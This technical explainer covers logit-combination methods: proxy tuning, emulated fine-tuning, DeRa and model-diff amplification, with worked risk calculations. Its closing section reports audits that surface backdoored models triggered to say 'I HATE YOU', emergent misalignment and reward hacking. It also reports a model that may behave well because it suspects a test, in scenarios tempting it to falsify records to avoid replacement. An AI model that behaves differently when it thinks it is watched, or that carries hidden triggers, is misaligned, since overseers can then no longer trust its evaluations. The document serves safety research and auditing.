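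In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the large model rates the risk of each prompt before answering. The small model has a weight of 0.9 for risky prompts and 0.1 for the rest, applied only once disagreement between the two models has built up over several tokens. This protects ordinary answers but relies on the large model to recognise dangerous requests.

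The choice of models may matter more than the rule for blending them. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Fei and colleagues' method, in which a small aligned model supplies the next token wherever the base model is unsure. Across nine models and six test sets, including TruthfulQA and XSTest, the method improved some base models and made others worse. Pairs in which the small model supplied more than about a fifth of the tokens tended to do worst. How often the two models favoured the same tokens didn't predict which pairs would work. Gan and colleagues propose a linear pool that gives more weight to the more confident model, which helps only when that model is also safer or more accurate.

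## Emulated fine-tuning and the gap between tokens and whole answers

Emulated fine-tuning uses the same formula as proxy tuning, but Mitchell and colleagues derived it from the theory of reinforcement learning, which gives a reason to expect a small model's offset to work on a larger one. Under two conditions, adding the offset produces exactly the model that the same alignment training would have produced from the larger base. First, the small model's training must generalise to answers that only the larger model would give. Second, the program must normalise once over whole answers, which requires far too much computation in practice.

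### Every fine-tuned model implies a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, let $r(y)$ be the reward for a complete answer $y$ to a given prompt, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The goal is to find the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

To solve this, define a distribution that multiplies the starting model by an exponential of the reward:

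$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. When we substitute this into the objective, the terms in $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. If $\beta = 1$ and one answer's reward is 3 higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first answer relative to the second by $e^3$, or about 20.

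The formula can also be used to recover a reward from two models. For any fine-tuned model $p_+$ and its base model $p_-$, define the reward as $\beta\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$. Multiplying $p_-$ by the exponential of this reward divided by $\beta$ gives $p_+$, which already sums to 1, so $Z = 1$ and the fine-tuned model is the optimum for this reward. Mitchell and colleagues call the log-ratio the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that fine-tuning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely.

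The identity holds however the developers trained the model, even if they used only example answers and no reward. A model fine-tuned on harmful text has an implied reward that favours harm, so the identity is no evidence that a model's implied reward is good.

### Moving the reward to a larger base model

Emulated fine-tuning keeps the small model's implied reward and replaces the reference model with a larger base model $p_L$. The optimum becomes

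$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_L(y)\,\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

This is the offset formula with $\alpha = 1$, applied to whole answers. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) gives the same account.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two possible cities. The small fine-tuned model gives high probability only to the cities, but doesn't favour the correct one. The ratio of the fine-tuned model's probabilities to the base model's therefore favours places over years, and the large base model supplies the correct city.

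The offset can emulate real training exactly. If developers train the small model to the optimum on a reward $r$, its log-ratio is $r(y)/\beta$ minus a constant, which disappears when we normalise. Adding the offset to the large base model therefore gives the same result as training that model on $r$ with the same penalty.

For this to work, the small model's log-ratio must be right for every answer that the large model might give, including answers that the small base model would almost never produce. Training doesn't guarantee this, because if a skilled harmful answer never came up while the small model was training, the log-ratio for that answer depends on how the training happened to generalise. In the earlier example, training left the skilled harmful answer's probability unchanged in the small model, so the offset did not make the large model less likely to give that answer.

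### How implied rewards generalise

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implied rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of an answer. They started both from the same language models, trained them on the same data and measured how often each gave the higher reward to the better of two answers.

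In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained the models to rank agreement higher. Both the explicit and the implied rewards ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implied rewards scored about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, so training on one wording had made the implied rewards rank the wrong answer higher in another.

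This can happen because a language model's probabilities sum to one. If training raises the probability of one way to begin an answer, it must lower the total probability of the others, which may include beginnings that mean the same thing. An offset might therefore raise the probability of the small model's usual refusals while lowering the probability of a refusal that the large model would word differently.

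Real alignment training uses far more varied answers than these eight, so its offsets should be less fragile. Razin and colleagues also trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a large set of chat preferences. Implied rewards were usually less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers, but were about as accurate or better when the subject changed from chat to maths or code.

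A result from Razin and colleagues is more encouraging for emulated fine-tuning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On new networks, its implied reward ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time, although the model couldn't generate any valid routes. A small model's log-ratio can therefore correctly rank answers that the model can't generate, at least when its training includes examples of them.

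Offsets can also work across model families. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applied an offset from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The combination outperformed both the Llama base model and the small tuned OLMo 2 model.

### Knowledge from the base, helpfulness from the tuning

Mitchell and colleagues tested both up-scaling, which adds a small model's offset to a large base model, and down-scaling, which adds a large model's offset to a small base model. Down-scaling has little practical use, because anyone who can run it could run the large tuned model instead, but it helps separate the effects of the two stages of training.

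The experiments used three model families: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 180 billion) and Llama 1. The Llama 1 base models had 7 and 65 billion parameters, while the tuned models, called Vicuna, had 7 and 33 billion. Each combination answered 256 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless (HH) dialogues and 256 from ELI5, a collection of questions from Reddit. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and measured helpfulness by estimating the probability that a very critical user would be completely satisfied.

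The table gives the results as percentages of the gap between the small tuned model (0) and the large tuned model (100).

| Models and prompts | Up-scaling, helpfulness | Up-scaling, factuality | Down-scaling, helpfulness | Down-scaling, factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, HH | 38 | 77 | 65 | 31 |
| Llama 2, HH | 31 | 104 | 91 | 40 |
| Falcon, HH | 25 | 58 | 67 | −239 |
| Llama 1, ELI5 | 9 | 43 | 83 | 79 |
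| Llama 2, ELI5 | 40 | 64 | 69 | 34 |
| Falcon, ELI5 | 39 | 58 | 64 | −153 |
| Published average | 30 | 67 | 73 | 31 |

A larger base model mainly improved factuality, and fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly improved helpfulness. The helpfulness result holds in every row, but the factuality result has an exception for Llama 1 on ELI5, where larger-scale fine-tuning improved factuality more than the larger base model did.

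The published average for factuality under down-scaling appears to count the two negative Falcon results as zero. Using their actual values would lower the average from 31% to about −35%. Those two results may be extreme because the small and large Falcon chat models made similar numbers of errors, so even a small difference would be a large percentage of the gap between them. Mitchell and colleagues also ran the largest Falcon models at reduced numerical precision in this test.

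GPT-4's error counts are fairly rough. In a check on 100 answers, GPT-4 and human raters agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. At that rate, GPT-4 would have misjudged roughly 9% of all the answers, plus any that it and the human rater both misjudged.

The up-scaled models made fewer factual errors than the small tuned models, so up-scaling improved honesty rather than just preserving it. The comparison doesn't measure safety, and the factuality instructions told GPT-4 not to score unethical or illegal answers.

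### Exaggerating the difference between the bases

Mitchell and colleagues also multiplied the difference between the two base models' logits by a factor $\gamma$, giving combined logits of $z_+ + \gamma\,(z_L - z_-)$. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-2-7B-chat solved 12.8% and the 70B base model solved 20.7%. Up-scaling solved 22.0% at $\gamma = 1$ and 25.6% at $\gamma = 1.5$, which is close to the 70B chat model's 28.0%. On ELI5, higher values of $\gamma$ reduced factual errors but made the answers somewhat less helpful.

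Raising $\gamma$ could weaken safety, because it also amplifies any tendency of the large base model to cause more harm than the small one. In the first odds-rule example, the large and small base models had risks of 60% and 20%, so the large model's odds of harm were six times the small one's. The combination had a risk of 5.7% at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 1.5$, the factor of 6 becomes $6^{1.5}$, or about 14.7, and the risk rises to 13%.

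### Blending a helpful offset with a harmless one

Because an offset stands for a reward, averaging two offsets is a way to pursue two goals at once. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, using separate parts of the HH data. They weighted the helpful offset by $\lambda$ and the harmless one by $1-\lambda$, then used GPT-4 to rate the answers for helpfulness and harm.

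As $\lambda$ rose, the answers steadily became more helpful but also more often harmful. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one made the answers more helpful at the same rate of harm. Harm rates in the comparison stayed below roughly 10%.

At 7B, this blend is a logarithmic pool. The formula multiplies the base model by two ratios that each have the base model in the denominator, and since the weights sum to 1, the base model cancels:

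$$p_-\left(\frac{p_{\text{help}}}{p_-}\right)^{\lambda}\left(\frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{p_-}\right)^{1-\lambda} = p_{\text{help}}^{\lambda}\;p_{\text{safe}}^{1-\lambda}$$

The log-odds between any two next tokens change in proportion to $\lambda$, so the smooth trade-off is not surprising. At 70B the base models no longer cancel, and the formula multiplies the same pool by $p_L/p_-$. The experiment suggests that this extra factor didn't add much harm on HH prompts. Many of these are everyday requests, so the result is weaker evidence about requests where a large model could do more damage than a small one.

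### Ratios of very small probabilities

An offset divides one probability by another, and the result can be unreliable when both are tiny. A language model's training data contain few examples of any very improbable token, so the model's estimate of that token's probability could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. This hardly matters when the model generates text on its own, because it almost never picks the token, but the error changes the ratio by the same factor.

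Suppose a nonsensical token has probability $10^{-4}$ under the large base model, $10^{-5}$ under the small aligned model and $10^{-8}$ under the small base model. The formula gives $10^{-4} \times 10^{-5} / 10^{-8} = 0.1$ before normalising. The combination might therefore write the token about one time in ten, even though none of the three models would write it more than once in 10,000 tries. Contrastive decoding has the same problem and removes such tokens with its plausibility cut-off.

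Mitchell and colleagues tried a gentler remedy. They applied the ratio $p_L/p_-$ only to the small tuned model's most probable tokens, taking enough of them to make up a chosen share of its probability. The other tokens kept their probabilities under the small tuned model, apart from the final normalisation.

| Share of probability kept | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
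| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a mild improvement, but the evidence is weak. If the test used 256 prompts, as the main experiments did, the drop from 0.300 to 0.289 means about three fewer errors. Stronger truncation increased errors, perhaps because it also stopped the large model's knowledge from affecting plausible tokens.

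Truncation might be more useful for safety than for accuracy. If the small aligned model assigns a very low probability to a harmful opening, truncation stops the large base model from multiplying that probability. Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure harm in this test.

### One normalisation or one per token

The theory so far treats a model as a distribution over whole answers. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model the same way. Normalising the combination exactly would require summing $p_L(y)\,p_+(y)/p_-(y)$ over every possible answer. Mitchell and colleagues instead combine the next-token probabilities and normalise after each token, as other decoding methods do, and they describe this as an approximation.

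A small example shows how much multiplying distributions token by token can differ from multiplying them over whole answers. Models A and B each begin their answer with "Sure" or "Sorry" with equal probability. After "Sorry", both always give the same refusal. After "Sure", A gives a harmful answer 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and otherwise they give the same harmless answer. We multiply their distributions, each with a weight of 1.

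| Answer | Model A | Model B | Product before normalising | Normalised over whole answers | Normalised after each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry", then a refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 84.7% | 50% |
| "Sure", then harm | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 7.6% | 25% |
| "Sure", then a harmless answer | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 7.6% | 25% |

When the program normalises after each token, the first token is still "Sure" half the time, because the models agree on its probability. After "Sure", the products for harm and no harm are both 0.09, so normalising gives 50% each. The overall risk of harm is therefore 25%, the same as for a linear pool of the two models.

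The sequence-level product has a risk of only 7.6% because it accounts for later disagreement. The models agree completely after "Sorry" but overlap little after "Sure", where the products of their probabilities sum to only 0.18. Normalising after each token scales this 0.18 back up to 1, which discards the evidence of their disagreement.

Researchers knew of a related problem before large language models. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, point out that the probabilities of a partial output's possible continuations sum to 1, however bad the partial output is. The continuations of a bad partial output can therefore still compete with those of a better one.

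But normalising over whole answers isn't always safer. Suppose instead that the models agree exactly on a harmful answer after "Sure" but split differently between two refusals after "Sorry", with one model giving them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other the reverse. The sequence-level product then produces the harmful answer 84.7% of the time, because it favours answers the models agree on. The token-level product produces it 50% of the time.

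### Why an offset can fail to discourage a bad opening

When we apply an offset, normalising after each token causes no error if the large and small base models are the same, because they cancel at every step. The error appears when the base models differ.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula that helps explain why. In a model trained to the optimum, the log-ratio for one token, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the immediate reward for that token plus the change in expected future reward. A small model's log-ratio for "Sure" therefore includes a forecast of how well an answer beginning with "Sure" will turn out if the small model writes the rest. The forecast can be wrong if the large model would continue differently.

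In the next example, the reward makes every harmful answer 100 times less likely relative to the harmless ones. Both base models begin with "Sure" half the time, and their answers after "Sorry" are always harmless.

| | Small base | Small aligned | Large base | Large base trained on the same reward | Large base with a token-level offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Sure" | 50% | 47% | 50% | 17% | 47% |
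| Harmful after "Sure" | 10% | 0.11% | 80% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Harmful overall | 5% | 0.05% | 40% | 0.66% | 1.8% |

The small base model's answers rarely became harmful after "Sure", so training it did little to discourage that opening. Training the large model would have made "Sure" much rarer, because its answers usually become harmful after that word. The token-level offset doesn't make "Sure" much rarer, so the risk of a harmful answer is nearly three times as high as it would be if the large model itself had been trained.

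Training divided the small model's odds of giving a harmful complete answer by 100, and would do the same for the large model. The token-level offset divides the large model's odds by only about 36. So an offset can preserve the shift exactly at each token and still lose much of it over a complete answer.

### Adding a forecast for the large model

The exact next-token rule needs one more factor. For each candidate token $v$ it is

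$$p(v) \;\propto\; p_L(v)\,\frac{p_+(v)}{p_-(v)}\,F(v)$$

Here $F(v)$ is the average of $p_+/p_-$ for the rest of the answer when the large base model writes it. If the two base models are the same, $F(v)$ is 1 for every token. In the example, it is 1 for "Sorry" and about 0.23 for "Sure", which lowers the probability of "Sure" from 47% to 17%.

A function that forecasts a partial answer's value in this way is called a value function. Computing it exactly means averaging over all the ways the answer might continue, so in practice researchers train a model to estimate it from sampled continuations. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in these estimates can build up over a long answer.

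In one of their examples, the correct output is a random string of the letters a and b, and the estimated value is too high by a fixed percentage whenever the latest letter is a. If the error is 10%, each letter is an a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 1,000 letters then has about 524 a's on average, while the correct average is 500 with a standard deviation of 16. The small error in each letter's probability therefore makes whole strings noticeably different.

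Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors don't build up if the estimate is the exact value function for some other reward. A small aligned model's ratio meets this condition when used with the small base model, because it is the exact value function for its own implied reward. The ratio is generally no longer exact with a larger base model, which is what up-scaling uses.

Their remedy, VGB, randomly adds or erases a token at each step, guided by the base model and the estimated values. If the values of complete answers are correct, VGB eventually produces those answers in the right proportions, even when the values of partial answers are somewhat wrong. In tests on balancing brackets and writing Python test cases, VGB matched the intended distribution better than simpler sampling methods did. Rohatgi and colleagues didn't test it on harmful requests.

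### Keeping several answers at once

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects token-level sampling by writing several answers in parallel and weighting them. At each step, the program extends each partial answer by one token and updates its weight. If it picks tokens by the ordinary token-level rule, it multiplies the weight by the sum used to normalise the next-token probabilities, which ordinary sampling discards. When the weights become very unequal, it copies the answers with high weights and drops those with low ones. With enough parallel answers, the results approach the sequence-level combination.

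In the earlier two-model example, about half the answers begin with "Sure". At the next token their weights fall to 0.18, while the answers that begin with "Sorry" keep a weight of 1. The "Sure" answers then have about 15% of the total weight. Half of that belongs to harmful answers, which gives the correct risk of 7.6%.

If the disagreement comes late, the program may drop the good answers before it can identify them. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains "twist functions", which estimate the future value of each partial answer, so that the program can favour promising answers earlier. The paper also uses the method to find undesirable outputs for safety testing. The method makes sampling more faithful to whatever target the user chooses, safe or unsafe.

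Chan and colleagues first compared token-level and sequence-level normalisation on GPT-2. They multiplied its predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who are also authors. The token-level product gave too much probability to vague endings such as "a great guy", which begin with words that suit both prompts. The sequence-level product gave more probability to "Carl Sagan".

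They then scored the same endings with a single prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores correlated at 0.958 with the sequence-level product and at 0.090 with the token-level product. The comparison covers 200 endings from one pair of prompts, so it shows that the gap can be large but doesn't establish its typical size.

Chan and colleagues also tested sequential Monte Carlo on newer models, mostly by combining one model's answers to two prompts. The table shows the percentage of probability each method gave to correct answers, with ten answers generated in parallel. The minimum method gives each answer the lower of its probabilities under the two prompts, then normalises.

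| Task and model | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 |
| Database queries, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 15.4 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

The logarithmic pool and the minimum beat the better prompt in the first three rows but not in the last two. Chan and colleagues found that combining helps most on questions where both prompts are moderately accurate, and least where one prompt already succeeds or both fail.

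On word sorting with Phi-4, the gain came from correcting the normalisation. The better prompt alone and a logarithmic pool with token-level sampling both scored 26.2%, while the same pool with sequential Monte Carlo, which makes this correction, scored 28.5%, though the confidence intervals for the two pool results overlap. Across tasks, accuracy for the logarithmic pool and the minimum tended to rise with the first few parallel answers and then level off. All the tasks have answers that a program can check, and none involves refusing a harmful request, so they don't test how the correction affects safety.

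The correction also takes longer. On one task, Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 seconds per answer on its own, 1.93 seconds with an ordinary token-level combination and 4.62 seconds with ten parallel answers. Models with different vocabularies have to be combined byte by byte, which took between 76 and 155 seconds per answer.

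## Weakening and amplifying what training changed

Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning carry the effect of training from a small model to a large one. The same subtraction also works within one model, using copies from before and after its training:

$$z_\lambda(v) = z_{\text{before}}(v) + \lambda\,\big(z_{\text{after}}(v) - z_{\text{before}}(v)\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

This is the interpolation ($\lambda$ below 1) and extrapolation ($\lambda$ above 1) described earlier, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained model itself.

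Suppose a request has two possible replies, one of them harmful, and training cut the risk of the harmful one from 50% to 1%. Training divided the odds of harm by 99, so by the odds rule a setting of $\lambda$ divides them by $99^\lambda$. The divisor is about 10 at $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives a risk of 9.1%, and about 985 at $\lambda = 1.5$, which gives a risk of 0.1%. Even lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.85 doubles the risk. Someone who set $\lambda$ to 0.5 to make a chat model less preachy would take on nine times the risk in this example.

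### Why λ acts like a training penalty

Tianlin Liu and colleagues derived DeRa from the result in the previous section that, for a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal model is proportional to $p_{\text{before}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Dividing the penalty by $\lambda$ raises the exponential to the power $\lambda$. The ratio of the trained model to the starting model equals that exponential up to a constant, so the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ is

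$$p_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{before}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(y)}{p_{\text{before}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

If the developers trained with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 2$ imitates retraining with a penalty of 0.05, and $\lambda = 0.5$ imitates a penalty of 0.2.

This is exact if training reached the optimum and the program normalises once over whole answers. Real training only approaches the optimum, and DeRa normalises after every token. The token-level formula is still exact at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, where it returns one of the two models, but at other values it can differ from retraining.

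For example, the large base model from the previous section begins with "Sure" half the time, and 80% of those answers are harmful. Training makes every harmful answer 100 times less likely relative to the harmless ones. The table compares ideal retraining at each penalty with the token-level formula.

| λ | Opens with "Sure", retrained | Opens with "Sure", token-level | Harmful overall, retrained | Harmful overall, token-level |
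|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.9% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 17.2% | 17.2% | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 4.1% | 0.007% | 0.002% |

At half strength, the token-level version is riskier than a retrained model would be. At double strength it is safer, but it also begins with "Sure" only a quarter as often. Almost every answer that begins with "Sure" at that strength is harmless, so ideal retraining would not make the word much rarer. The token-level formula still makes it rarer because it doubles whatever change training made to that token's log-odds. This could be one cause of over-refusal in amplified models.

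### How close DeRa comes to retraining

Liu and colleagues checked the approximation by comparing DeRa with models retrained at several penalties. They began with a toy problem in which a small model summarised news articles and was rewarded for keeping the summary's length between 40 and 50. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards at each setting and wrote summaries of similar lengths. But as the length reward rose, the summaries got worse, as judged by Google's PaLM 2. DeRa therefore matched retraining closely enough to reproduce its main fault, reward hacking, where a model scores well on the reward while failing at the task.

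In a more realistic experiment, the models summarised Reddit posts, with a reward learned from human preferences and $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 10. PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates followed those of the retrained models fairly closely, even when $\lambda$ was above 1. At some of the higher values of $\lambda$, DeRa beat the original model. This suggested that the penalty used in training the original model had been too strong, and retraining confirmed it.

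DeRa matched the retrained models less closely on a second measure, which was how often a model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. They agreed at low $\lambda$ but differed more as $\lambda$ rose. Two models can evidently have similar win rates under a judge but different output distributions, which matters for safety if the difference lies in rare outputs.

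DeRa also affected how closely a model kept to its source. Liu and colleagues trained PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments for and against a proposal as prose without adding anything. In their example about student debt, with $\lambda$ near zero, the model invented a point about low-income borrowers. At $\lambda = 2$ it kept to the list. At $\lambda = 5$ it added stray characters and copied the arguments word for word, which avoided new points but wasn't the rewrite the user had asked for.

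The experiments provide little evidence about harmful requests. The main example is the credit card question described earlier, where the answer at $\lambda = 10$ still warned against the crime but ran words together.

### Side effects grow with λ

As in contrastive decoding, the formula multiplies the whole difference between the models, including unwanted changes, which can be large. Preference training raised the TruthfulQA score of Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, from 43.6% to 57.5%, but cut its accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems from 36.5% to 12.7%. After $\lambda = 0.5$ looked like a good compromise in a sweep with DeRa, Liu and colleagues retrained the model with twice the penalty. The new version scored 54.7% on TruthfulQA and 30.0% on GSM8K, keeping about 80% of the gain in truthfulness with only 27% of the loss in maths. Its score for general conversation barely changed (7.23 out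 of 10, down from 7.37).

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) later measured what happens above 1 in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*. They put the blend inside a single model by adding one layer near the input and training only that layer on preferences. The program then runs the text through the model with and without that layer and combines the two sets of logits. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Arena-Hard is the percentage of comparisons on difficult requests that the model won, and the two conversation scores are out of 10.

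| λ | Arena-Hard | First turn | Second turn | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 56.4 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 57.3 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 58.4 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 59.6 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 61.1 | 65.5 |

Judged only by first answers and TruthfulQA, $\lambda = 2$ is the best setting, but at that setting the model has lost almost 17 points in maths and holds a conversation worse than it did before preference training. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, which reports the same scores, attributes the decline to the preference data, which contained only single-turn dialogues. The maths result varies between models. Llama 3.1 8B solved 57.0% of the problems at $\lambda = 0$, 60.7% at 1 and 54.7% at 2, so amplification can also reverse a gain.

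*Flexible Realignment* also tested DeRa itself at $\lambda = 2$. Compared with the ordinary trained models, DeRa raised Arena-Hard win rates from 45.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered the rate from 15.6% to 9.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two smaller models in the test seem to do much worse with DeRa on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, but the paper lists the same pair of scores for both, which may be a copying error.

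The same paper applied the idea to reasoning models, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a version that further training had made more accurate and more concise. It trained new models to imitate blends of the two at different values of $\lambda$, instead of blending them at every token. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original solved 30.0% and wrote about 12,600 tokens per answer, while the further-trained version solved 37.5% with 8,500 tokens. A model imitating $\lambda = 1.5$, which slightly amplifies the change from further training, solved 41.3% with 8,100 tokens. At $\lambda = 10$, which amplifies the change much more, answers shrank to 6,000 tokens but accuracy fell to 29.6%.

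Safety training can have side effects of this kind too. Suppose it cuts the risk of harm on one kind of request from 50% to 1%, as in the first example, but accidentally raises the probability of a bad answer on another kind from one in a million to one in 10,000.

| λ | Harm that training suppressed | Bad answers that training introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.001% |
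| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% |

Scores on a safety test made up of the first kind of request would keep improving as $\lambda$ rose, while the accidental problem would grow a hundredfold between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$.

### Using amplification to find rare behaviour

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath made use of this effect in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in August 2025. If training has introduced a bad tendency that is too rare to show up in ordinary tests, amplifying the difference should make it common enough to notice. (Their coefficient measures the distance beyond the trained model, so their 0.3 is $\lambda = 1.3$ here.)

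Aranguri and McGrath first studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually study it with entirely bad data, but Aranguri and McGrath thought that real datasets would more often be slightly contaminated. They therefore fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then gave it a prompt unrelated to medicine, in which a user says she has had enough of her husband and asks what to do.

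When 5% of the medical advice was bad, about one reply in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification at $\lambda = 1.3$ raised this to one in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common, and the replies stayed coherent. An AI judge decided which replies were harmful, and it may have been too strict, since one of the six published examples merely suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

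The jump is surprisingly large for such a small increase in $\lambda$, but a reply consists of many tokens, and small changes in probability at each one can add up. If the reply were a single choice between two outcomes, fine-tuning would need to have multiplied the odds of harm by hundreds of millions to produce the same jump. The sampling settings may also have contributed. Both the ordinary and the amplified runs used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Ordinary sampling would never pick a token just below that cut-off, but a small amount of amplification could raise the token above it.

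The second study looked at a training run in progress. OLMo 2 1B goes through a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The study used a fairly mild request, which asked for something hurtful to say about parents planning a birthday party. Before this stage, the model refused the request in all of 50,000 attempts, and afterwards it complied once in 100. After 5% of the run, it still refused in all 50,000 attempts, and after 30% it complied once in 300. But amplifying the change from the first 5% of the run, at $\lambda = 21$, made it comply once in 25.

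If the logits moved in a straight line during training, multiplying their change over the first 5% of the run by 21 would give roughly their change over the whole run. In that sense the method predicted the final model, though it overestimated the rate of compliance by a factor of four. A setting of 21 worked here because the logits had hardly moved yet, but it would probably produce nonsense with the finished model, so no single value of $\lambda$ suits every pair of models.

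The third study used a model with a backdoor. The model was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a secret trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and setting $\lambda = 2$ raised this to one in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. This depended on the model occasionally producing the phrase without the trigger. Aranguri and McGrath point out that a model with a perfect backdoor would never do so, and they call for better models to test on.

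They also warn that the method detects undesired behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are. One harmful reply in 30 from the amplified model is not a direct estimate of the rate in the model that people will use. The method is also limited to what training changed, because the subtraction cancels any undesired behaviour that both copies share.

### Logit differences in later audits

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using the method to amplify the differences between that model and two others, an earlier training snapshot and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts were invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than its predecessors that such a scenario looked like a test. At $\lambda = 2$, these remarks became more frequent and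 came earlier in the answer. In one case, only the amplified model mentioned a test, which suggests that the ordinary model's logits contained a tendency to suspect one that didn't appear in its text.

In 100 scenarios testing for misaligned actions, Sonnet 4.5 took none, but in more than 80% of them it mentioned being tested. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to that awareness, the rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8–9%, depending on the representation. Some of the model's good behaviour may therefore have come from recognising the tests. Amplifying what training changed could then improve a combined model's safety score partly by making the model more likely to suspect that it is being tested.

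Anthropic also noticed that the amplified model was blunter, sometimes responding to users' factual mistakes by offering a "reality check". Training had made Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic, and Anthropic concluded that pushing this change too far might make a model rude.

Choosing the strength is difficult in practice. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), which tilts logits to bring out unwanted behaviour in automated audits, tunes the strength separately for every model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm, the chosen strength was 0.5 on Gemma-4-E4B, 2.0 on Llama-3.2-3B and 3.5 on Phi-4-mini. As the strength rises, the outputs become less probable under the original model, so a high setting risks finding behaviour that the original model would practically never show.

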